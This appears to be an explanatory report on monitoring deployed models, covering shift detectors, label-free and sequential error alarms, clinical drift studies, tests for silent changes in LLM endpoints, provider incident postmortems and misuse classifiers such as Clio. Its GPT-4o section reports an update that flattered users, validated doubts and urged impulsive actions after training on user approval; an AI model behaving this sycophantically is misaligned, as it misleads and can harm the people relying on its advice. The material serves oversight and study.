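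Even a justified alarm may not show what to do. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025), in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a review of 94 studies, describe an imagined online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. A sudden drop in visits from younger users could set off the same alert for three different reasons. An advertising campaign might have brought in more older shoppers, in which case the shop can wait. A rival's sale might have changed how young people behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or someone might have changed a data format without telling anyone, in which case the software needs repair. The review also reports that engineers become tired of alerts when they set thresholds without knowing what is normal for the business. Leest and colleagues propose recording context such as campaign dates and data errors alongside the statistics.

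### How well do shift detectors work?

Rabanser and colleagues compared many detectors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They altered the new images in several ways, including adding noise, rotating them and removing examples of one class. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected and the number of images available to the detector. The table gives the share of cases in which each of three detectors found the change, at a 5% significance level.

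| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Separate tests on the image model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The most successful approach was to run Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the probabilities that the image model already assigns to each class, so any such model can also serve as its own shift detector. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did badly when there were few images, because it had only half of them to learn from.

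The strength of the change mattered at least as much as the method. With 10,000 images, the best method detected every large change but only 54% of small ones. These percentages would be different with another set of changes, and they are weak evidence of the detection rate in a hospital. Detections of harmless changes also count as successes in these figures.

Later work on medical images has turned to what a detected shift means. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested three detectors on X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged and on artificial changes. It concludes that performance alone is a poor proxy for data drift, and that detection depends heavily on sample size and on the patients. This supports monitoring inputs as well as accuracy, particularly where labels are expensive. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, a paper on chest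 X-rays, examines what a hospital should conclude when monitors of the images and of the model's outputs disagree, and what action that justifies.

### When the correct answers are late or missing

A monitor can use the model's confidence to estimate its accuracy without labels. If a patient's score is 80%, the prediction that the patient will return should be right 80% of the time. If the score is 10%, the prediction that the patient will stay away should be right 90% of the time. Averaging these figures over all patients gives the expected accuracy. For the hospital, the estimate is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 90% = 87%, which was correct before the home visits began.

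The method assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that events it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. This assumption fails for home visits. The model's confidence does not drop, so the estimate stays at 87% when the true figure is 69%. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out that monitors without labels need such assumptions to control false alarms, and that the assumptions are hard to check.

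A small labelled sample can therefore reveal a large fall in accuracy. With 100 random cases, the hospital can measure an accuracy of 69% to within about nine points either way, which is more than enough to notice a fall from 87%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller fall, from 87% to 84%, it would need roughly 800 labelled cases.

The sample also has to be representative, and delayed labels make this harder. If a patient returns on day three, the hospital has the label that day, but it can't confirm that a patient has stayed away until day 30 has passed. Staff who score each case as soon as its label arrives will therefore have too many readmissions in their sample. They have to wait the full 30 days for every patient before scoring any of the cases.

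Some methods choose deliberately which cases to label. Rabanser and colleagues labeled the images that their classifier was most confident were new, then checked the model's accuracy on them. They found this a good guide to whether a shift was harmful, and it required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But it also requires someone to supply the correct answers, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. Dolin and colleagues suggest concentrating labels where the model is least certain. That would work in the home-visit example, because the model is less confident about frail patients (80%) than about everyone else (90%), and its new errors are all among the frail. It would work badly if the new errors were among the patients for whom the model is most confident.

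Hospitals can also use a substitute for the label, such as a billing code, or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission. Dolin and colleagues warn that such substitutes are noisy and may themselves become less reliable over time.

A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones from a second model. Suppose the second model predicts the outcomes of 1,500 patients, and the risk score differs from 20% of those predictions, which alone would suggest an error rate of 20%. The hospital also has true labels for 100 patients. For those patients, the risk score differs from 22% of the second model's predictions and from 31% of the true outcomes. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by nine percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 20% + 9% = 29%.

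More generally, the estimate is:

true error on labelled cases + η × (synthetic error on unlabelled cases − synthetic error on labelled cases)

The weight η controls how much the synthetic labels count. At η = 1 the formula gives 29%, and at η = 0 it gives 31%, the result from the true labels alone. Both estimates are right on average, however bad the second model is, provided that the labelled and unlabelled patients come from the same population. A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate. Zhang and colleagues set η from earlier data according to how closely the synthetic errors track the true ones, so the synthetic labels count for little when the second model is poor.

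### Alarms that depend on error

Many shifts are harmless, so Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should sound only when the model's error has risen by more than an agreed amount. They also want a monitor that people can check as often as they like without causing more false alarms.

Ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms when they are repeated. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every month on fresh data, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated the problem on simulated data, using a standard method that should be wrong 10% of the time. The method met that rate when used once, but when they recalculated the result as new data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%. Corrections such as Bonferroni's can bring the overall error rate back within its limit, but they make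 the test slower to detect real problems.

Their own method has three steps:

1. Before release, measure the model's error on labelled cases and calculate an upper bound on its true value.
2. As labels arrive after release, calculate a lower bound on the average error so far. This bound has to hold at every moment at once, with a chosen probability, rather than at one fixed time.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

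For the hospital, suppose the error on 1,000 patients before release is 13%, with an upper bound of 15.5%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the alarm sounds if the lower bound on the live error ever passes 20.5%. A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any type of drift, even if the data keep changing, but it requires independent cases and a loss (a score for how wrong each prediction is) that cannot exceed some maximum.

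In simulations, Podkopaev and Ramdas compared their own test with a method that looks for any departure from stable data. That method behaved much the same whether a slow drift was harmless or harmful. Their test is designed to tell harmful drift from harmless drift, but it needs true labels.

When the data may drift, the method tracks the average error since release, so a long good record hides a recent failure. Suppose the hospital's error stays at 13% for a year and then jumps to 31%. With equal numbers of patients each month, the average takes nearly five months to rise above the alarm threshold of 18% (the original 13% plus a tolerance of five percentage points). Even a monitor with perfect information could not raise this alarm sooner.

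As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees the hospital a minimum average time before a false alarm, instead of a cap on the chance of ever having one. If the hospital starts a test every day, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, that average is at least 1,000 days. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another scheme, in which the expected detection delay gets shorter as the rise in error gets larger.

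Zhang and colleagues add synthetic labels to the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas while keeping its control of false alarms. In their main experiments, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. When they gradually added noise to images, the average error passed the limit at step 600. The monitor that used both true and synthetic labels raised an alarm at about step 760, and the one that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no true labels never raised an alarm.

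The result was similar for a small language model answering test questions, where correct answers are easy to define. The average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The quality of the second model, which supplied the synthetic labels, made more difference. The alarm came at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at about step 509 with the weakest of the five models tested.

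Synthetic labels therefore help modestly. In the image experiment, they reduced the number of true labels needed by about 40, but still left a delay of 160 steps. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, which is high for a hospital. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

### Evidence from clinical models

The US Veterans Health Administration uses a risk score called CAN nationwide. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined how the score's performance changed, looking separately at 2016 to 2019, when change was gradual, and at the sudden disruption of the COVID-19 pandemic. Drift was relatively minor in the earlier period, so annual checks might have seemed excessive just before the pandemic changed how hospitals worked. The study cautions that a model may drift more where patients are more diverse or care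 changes faster. It recommends regular audits that cover shifts in patients and clinical practice as well as performance.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* used the records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in Toronto. Its monitoring system used no labels and detected significant shifts due to patients' demographics, hospital type, admission source and laboratory tests. The researchers updated their models when the system detected drift, which significantly improved performance during the pandemic. This is encouraging evidence for monitoring inputs. It is consistent with the home-visit example because the pandemic changed the patients in ways that appeared in the input data, whereas home visits would not. The study measured improvement in the models' predictions, not in patients' outcomes.

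Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring of deployed models should be standard in digital health and statistically valid, meaning that a method has known error rates, rests on assumptions stated in advance and gives reproducible results. They describe current practice as mostly manual and sporadic, so clinicians may notice a decline in performance only after it has harmed patients.

One proposal is to test separately whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than a clinically meaningful amount. A further test identifies which kinds of patient the model gets wrong, because averages can hide a failure in a small group. If accuracy drops by 40 points for 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only two points.

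Dolin and colleagues also see problems with three alternatives. A model that keeps learning from new data might avoid drift altogether, but it needs a steady supply of labels, and regulators would have no fixed version to examine. Bayesian methods that estimate when a change occurred need sound prior assumptions, which hospitals rarely have. Conformal methods assume that the order of cases doesn't matter, and Dolin and colleagues object that patients' data are correlated over time and within hospitals.

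That objection partly applies to their proposal too. Their tests assume that cases within each period are independent, which is false if the same patient appears several times or one ward has an outbreak. They acknowledge this limit and leave it to future work. The case for explicit error rates is still strong, because a hospital that knows its monitor's assumptions can at least check them. But the position paper offers no trial showing that hospitals with such monitoring catch more failures. It also doesn't cover language models, whose varied outputs need other methods.

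### What "risk" means in this literature

In statistics, "risk" means expected loss, so "risk monitoring" usually means tracking average prediction error. In the simplest case, a wrong prediction scores 1 and a right one scores 0, and the risk is the error rate. Banerjee and Raju define risk as expected harm, yet they list the method of Zhang and colleagues among those that continually track risk. Both kinds of risk are averages of losses, but the loss is prediction error in one and harm in the other.

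A hospital can make the monitored risk reflect actual harm more closely by giving some errors more weight. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows this, so a missed readmission could count ten times as much as an unnecessary follow-up call. The monitored risk would still include only harm that staff can attribute to a single prediction and score against a correct answer. Because the method requires each loss to have a maximum, it suits frequent, limited errors better than rare disasters.

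Rotalinti and colleagues observe that a large change in a model's performance may not matter clinically, while a small one may have outsized consequences. Dolin and colleagues recommend that hospitals separately track treatment patterns, delays and patients' outcomes.

In the home-visit example, error and harm move in opposite directions. The "risk" rises from 13% to 31%, while 180 fewer patients a month return to hospital. If the hospital later stops the visits to save money, readmissions rise again and the "risk" falls back to 13%.

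## How is a change in a deployed language model detected?

A readmission score is one number for each patient, and a month later the hospital can check it against what happened. A language model's answer to an open question has no single correct version, so there is often no label to check it against. Sorting the answers into groups, as the population stability index does, also helps little because so many different answers are possible. Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (words or pieces of words), which allows about 10^1277 different answers of 250 tokens. Two large samples of answers may have none in common.

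The hospital also knew that its model had stayed the same. People who use a language model through an API (a connection that lets one program send requests to another) usually don't know whether the model has changed. The provider can change the model's weights (its trained parameters), the system prompt, the tools, or the chips and software that run the model, often without telling anyone.

In autumn 2025 many users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had got worse, but part of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how they used it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI put a team on the problem full time and found no single large cause, though it did find small faults, including a bug that made the model switch languages in mid-sentence and affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools to Codex. In a growing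 share of sessions, the conversation became so long that the model had to summarise it and start afresh, which lowers accuracy.

Many monitors get around this by keeping the questions fixed and watching the answers.

### Asking the same questions again

The simplest method is to rerun a set of prompts on a schedule. *ChatLog* (2023) put questions from 21 benchmarks to ChatGPT, some daily and some monthly, and stored the responses.

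*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known early study of this kind, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. One task was to say whether a number is prime. On 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked the models to think step by step, but GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June, usually just yes or no.

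In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagreed with the many readers who took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The first version of the study had tested only primes, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", without either really checking. The March version would list the possible factors and then give an answer without doing the divisions.

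GPT-4's score of 84% in Chen and colleagues' revised study, which added 500 composite numbers, is not evidence that it could test for primes. The score appears to contradict the reply, because a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%. But Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. About 67% of those are divisible by 2 or 5, which can be seen from the last digit. A model that checked only the last digit and otherwise answered "prime" would get every prime and 67% of the composites right, or about 84% overall. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked that way.

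The study's coding result has a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues tested whether the code would run exactly as returned, and the June version of GPT-4 tended to add text around the code. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test did not check whether the code itself was correct.

They argued more broadly that fine-tuning, the cheap additional training that providers do regularly, changes a model's behaviour much more than its capability. A model may still be able to do a task but need a different prompt. They conceded that this is little comfort to users, because a prompt or program that relied on the old behaviour can still stop working. The models are now long outdated, and OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, so the study was not evidence of a secret change. The study also could not show when in those three months the change happened.

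*ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* reports that the share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered fell to 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's share rose from 2% to 8%. If some of those answers could have helped someone do harm, the updates reduced the external risk from GPT-4, whose prime-number score fell, and increased it for GPT-3.5, whose score rose. The study did not measure whether the answers would have been useful for doing harm.

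### Using a second model as the grader

When answers have no fixed correct form, a monitor can use a second model to grade them against written criteria. This is much cheaper than paying a pharmacist to grade them, but the grader can drift too. GPT-4's default answer to a yes-or-no question apparently flipped within three months. A grader that answers "Is this reply acceptable?" could change in the same way, and every system it graded would then seem to improve or decline at once.

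Keeping old answers and grading them again shows how much of a change in score comes from the grader. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of the pharmacy assistant's answers in January and 84% in June. When the pharmacy has it regrade January's answers in June, it accepts only 85% of them. Five of the six points therefore come from the grader and one from the assistant. Using a fixed version of the grader avoids the problem for as long as the provider keeps that version running. Neither precaution shows whether the grader's marks were right to begin with, so the pharmacist still has to mark a sample. That sample can be used to correct the grader's score, just as a few true labels can correct many synthetic ones.

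### Does the endpoint still serve the same model?

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test of whether two sets of answers come from the same model. One set might come from weights the developer has published and the other from a commercial endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a particular model), or both might come from one endpoint at different times. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

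It compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts the matches:

distance = average matches within set 1 + average matches within set 2 − 2 × average matches between the sets

Suppose the original model answers "the red apple" and "the red pear", and the endpoint answers "a green apple" and "a green pear". The two answers within each set match in two word positions, while answers from different sets match in 0.5 positions on average. The distance between the sets is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. It would be around zero if both sets came from the same model. To check whether the difference is due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the models probably differ.

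In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences came from watermarking, which alters word choice so that people can trace the text, and from quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also detected a change when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code, even though the prompts were about Wikipedia articles, so changes meant for one use evidently affect a model's answers in others.

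They then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published Llama weights. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

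An endpoint that fails the test is not necessarily worse. On a coding task, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance between two endpoints' outputs and the gap in their accuracy (R² = 0.39).

Later researchers have mostly tried to make such tests cheap enough to run all the time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, mention a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These show how probable each candidate was, so they carry much more information than the token itself. They fluctuate between requests, so the test compares averages over many requests.

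The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test and $332 for a 100-question algebra benchmark. The main drawback is that the method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return.

Over four months, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly. The count is therefore plausible but largely unconfirmed.

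*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need log probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token. With randomness set to its minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these "border inputs" sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. Border inputs can be found by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. A prompt with an exact tie has a three-in-four chance of being kept.

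Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One matched a redirect listed in Together AI's public changelog, where the company had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different one twice its size.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the meaning of answers rather than single tokens. Every few hours, the monitor sends 800 short requests and adds up the evidence of a change since the last stable period. In the paper's own trials, it detected a new model, a new version, quantization or different serving software at the next check. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls randomness, took 18 checks to detect. In real use, one provider of the model Kimi K2 set off an alarm at nearly every check, while the endpoint run by the model's developer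 set off none. Another provider confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

That last alarm was correct, but the customer may not have cared. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish honest differences in settings from fraud. Honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, all of which alter the text. A dishonest provider might send 10% of requests to a cheaper model and bill for the expensive one. The test scores how improbable each answer is under the claimed model, adjusts for any shift that affects all the answers together, and counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations out.

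The test in *API-TAIL* had a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints believed to be honest. With 200 requests and one in ten diverted to a substitute model, it caught the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the style of request. An adapted version of Gao's test, calibrated for the same range of honest settings, caught none. However, *API-TAIL* completely missed one substitute when the requests resembled ordinary use. It also needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to audit GPT or Claude.

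### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Before releasing a new version to everyone, a provider can compare it with the old one in an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version and the rest keep the old one. This controls for changes in what people ask, but the test detects a change in the model only if the provider measures something the change affects.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before release, the company had run automated evaluations, which generally looked good, and an A/B test, in which users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation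 for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable evaluation and A/B test results, and it decided to rely on the results.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training. A model trained on users' approval will tend to do well in a test that measures it. OpenAI believes that adding these ratings, along with other changes, weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

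The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

In this case, external risk very probably rose while measured quality also rose. The fault reached a huge number of people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. That change would have raised the possible harm from flattery even if the model had not become more flattering. Nobody has published an estimate of the harm done in those few days.

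### Three bugs in Claude

Users noticed a real loss of quality in Claude that Anthropic's tests did not detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces the complaints to three separate bugs.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests sent many more to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. If a user's first request went to the wrong server, later requests were likely to go there too, so some users had a consistently bad experience while others noticed nothing.

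The second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. For example, someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer.

The third problem affected one type of chip. Two steps in choosing the next token used numbers of different precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable, so the most probable token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had worked around this in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for ranking the tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain settings and numbers of simultaneous requests, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

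Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. It deployed a fix for the first bug on 4 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic announced in its public log of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay. Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer could still pass. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic normally releases changes to a small "canary" group first, but that did not catch the bugs.

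A fault in 0.8% of requests is hard to detect from user complaints. Suppose users normally complain about 2% of answers, but about 12% of those affected by the fault. The overall complaint rate would rise only from 2% to 2.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a company would need about 490,000 answers in the canary group and as many in the comparison group. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the rate would rise to 3.6%, and about 1,700 answers in each group would be enough. An outside test of 200 requests would have contained one or two faulty answers at first and 32 in the worst hour.

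The bugs probably did little to increase the risk from misuse, because a model that makes more mistakes is usually less helpful to attackers too. They more likely harmed people who relied on faulty code. But Anthropic's account has no figures on whether Claude refused harmful requests as reliably on the misconfigured servers, so it is unclear whether the safeguards also got worse.

### Changes outside the model

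Testing a model through its API can miss changes in the products that use it. On 14 April 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported widespread complaints about Claude's performance. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes in its products. The API had not changed, so tests through it would have found nothing wrong.

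On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code because long pauses made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company thought the tradeoff was worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April. The change was deliberate, and no drift detector could have determined whether the shorter waits were worth the lower intelligence.

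On 26 March, engineers made a change meant to speed up sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier decisions. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from staff, who often used a different version of the product from the public.

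The third change, on 16 April, added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. The change had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss without a large sample.

External risk may have fallen slightly during these weeks, since the changes would have hampered attackers' coding too.

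Some changes have no obvious effect on quality or risk. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors, a change that did not lower evaluation scores. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. A personality setting called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. The training for that setting had accidentally rewarded creature metaphors, and the habit then spread. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, OpenAI measured the change after a safety researcher asked it to include those words in a study of the chatbot's verbal habits. This habit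 was harmless, but the same kind of training error could spread a harmful one, and monitors that count words would miss it if nobody had thought to include the relevant words.

### How long did the changes last?

The table gives the time from each change to its reversal or first fix. For the third Claude bug, the time runs to the last confirmed rollback.

| Change | In effect | Days | How it came to light |
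|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 to 29 April 2025 | 5 | Early usage and user feedback |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | Investigation after complaints |
| Stray characters in Claude's output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | Investigation after complaints |
| Fault in ranking Claude's next tokens | 26 August to 12 September 2025 | 17 | Investigation and further complaints |
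| Less reasoning in Claude Code | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | User feedback |
| Lost reasoning in Claude Code | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | Investigation after complaints |
| Length limit in Claude Code | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | Broader evaluations during the investigation |

The median is 15 days. Companies spent much of that time working out what the complaints meant, rather than waiting for them. Anthropic received reports in early August 2025 and again in early March 2026, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual complaints. OpenAI was faster with GPT-4o, partly because the change was easy to notice and reached everyone at once, and partly because the company had an earlier version ready to restore.

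Automated endpoint tests could shorten some of these delays to hours, but only for changes that affect a large share of requests and reach the tested endpoint. The tests would also raise alarms about harmless hardware changes, which someone would have to investigate.

Seven changes at two companies are a small sample, and a skewed one, because it includes only changes that users noticed and the providers chose to explain. Complaints are especially unlikely to reveal weaker safeguards, because a person whose harmful request suddenly works has good reason not to report it. Leshin and colleagues warn that earlier safety tests may no longer apply once a model has silently changed. An alarm from an endpoint test is therefore a good reason to repeat the red-team tests, even if customers are happy with the answers.

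## How do providers detect misuse, and what do their figures measure?

People rarely complain when a model helps them do harm, so a provider has to look for misuse in its own traffic. If someone uses a general-purpose assistant to write messages for a romance scam, the first hint may come from a classifier that scores every conversation, a search for similar conversations across many accounts, or a source outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's own detection tools, public sources, and partners who share intelligence. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) adds reports from users.

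An investigator then reads the suspicious conversations, checks whether other accounts belong to the same operation and, if the evidence allows, works out who is behind it. The company bans the accounts, uses the findings to improve its safeguards and sometimes publishes the case. Google says it takes similar measures for its Gemini models, including using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling accounts.

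Classifiers miss some cases of misuse, investigators never get to others, and companies publish only a few of those that end in a ban. Counts of flags, bans and published cases can therefore move in different directions, and none of them measures how many people misuse the model.

Detection is simplest for files already identified as illegal. The provider computes a short code, or hash, from each uploaded file and compares it with the hashes of known images of child sexual abuse. This method produced 12,614 of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. A classifier for new material produced another 2,018. Hash matching can't identify a new scam message or a question about poisons, so the provider has to judge the text itself.

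### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. This share is called the base rate, and here it means that 100 conversations are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent conversations would flag 95 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones. Despite these low error rates, its precision (the share of flags that are correct) would be under 1%.

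A second model can recheck the flagged conversations. It can be larger and slower because it handles only a thousandth of the traffic. Suppose it keeps 99% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms.

| Stage | Malicious | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first classifier | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 94 | 100 | 48% |

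At ten minutes per conversation, an investigator would need about 1,680 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work, to read everything the first classifier flagged. The second stage would reduce this to 32 hours but miss one more case.

The 48% precision depends on the second stage making different mistakes from the first. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged job applications, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A second model might wrongly flag the same texts. If it kept 10% of the false positives instead of 1%, precision would fall to about 9%.

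Because so many flags are false, the total number of flags is also a poor measure of misuse. If malicious conversations became ten times as common, the first classifier would flag about 10,950 conversations instead of 10,100, a rise of just 8%. A small drift in its false positive rate, from 0.1% to 0.11%, would add more flags than that. The tenfold rise is much clearer after the second stage, where the number of flags would go from 194 to about 1,040.

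Providers can also improve precision by looking at whole accounts. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten each, and ten of those accounts produced all the malicious ones. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least two flags, and false flags fall at random, it will almost certainly find all ten, along with about 45 innocent accounts, for a precision of 18% without a second stage. In practice, false flags cluster in certain accounts, because someone who plays Dungeons & Dragons every week may set off the classifier every week.

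### Finding patterns with Clio

Clio, the system that turned up these mistakes, is Anthropic's tool for studying conversations in bulk without having people read them. A classifier looks for kinds of misuse that the company already knows about, whereas Clio groups whatever people are doing and lets analysts look for surprises. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation by answering a set question, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
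2. Clio converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
4. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that analysts can start with a broad heading such as writing and move down to narrower ones.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, at 2024 prices.

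To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, spread over 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. On a similar set of harmful conversations, covering 18 topics, it assigned 84% correctly. The researchers attribute the difference partly to Claude's tendency to avoid harmful material, which probably also lowered the quality of the artificial conversations, and partly to overlap between the topics.

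The 84% is the more relevant figure for misuse, but it doesn't measure how often Clio would find a real campaign. The test set contained roughly a thousand conversations on each harmful topic, whereas a real campaign might consist of a few dozen among millions of harmless ones.

A privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations found that about 10% contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. That fell to about 1.5% after the first summary, and the auditor found none in the group descriptions that analysts see. The auditor was a language model that had been correct on about 98% of 1,237 test examples. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that privacy is difficult to guarantee formally for free text, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how someone could extract private information from Clio's output.

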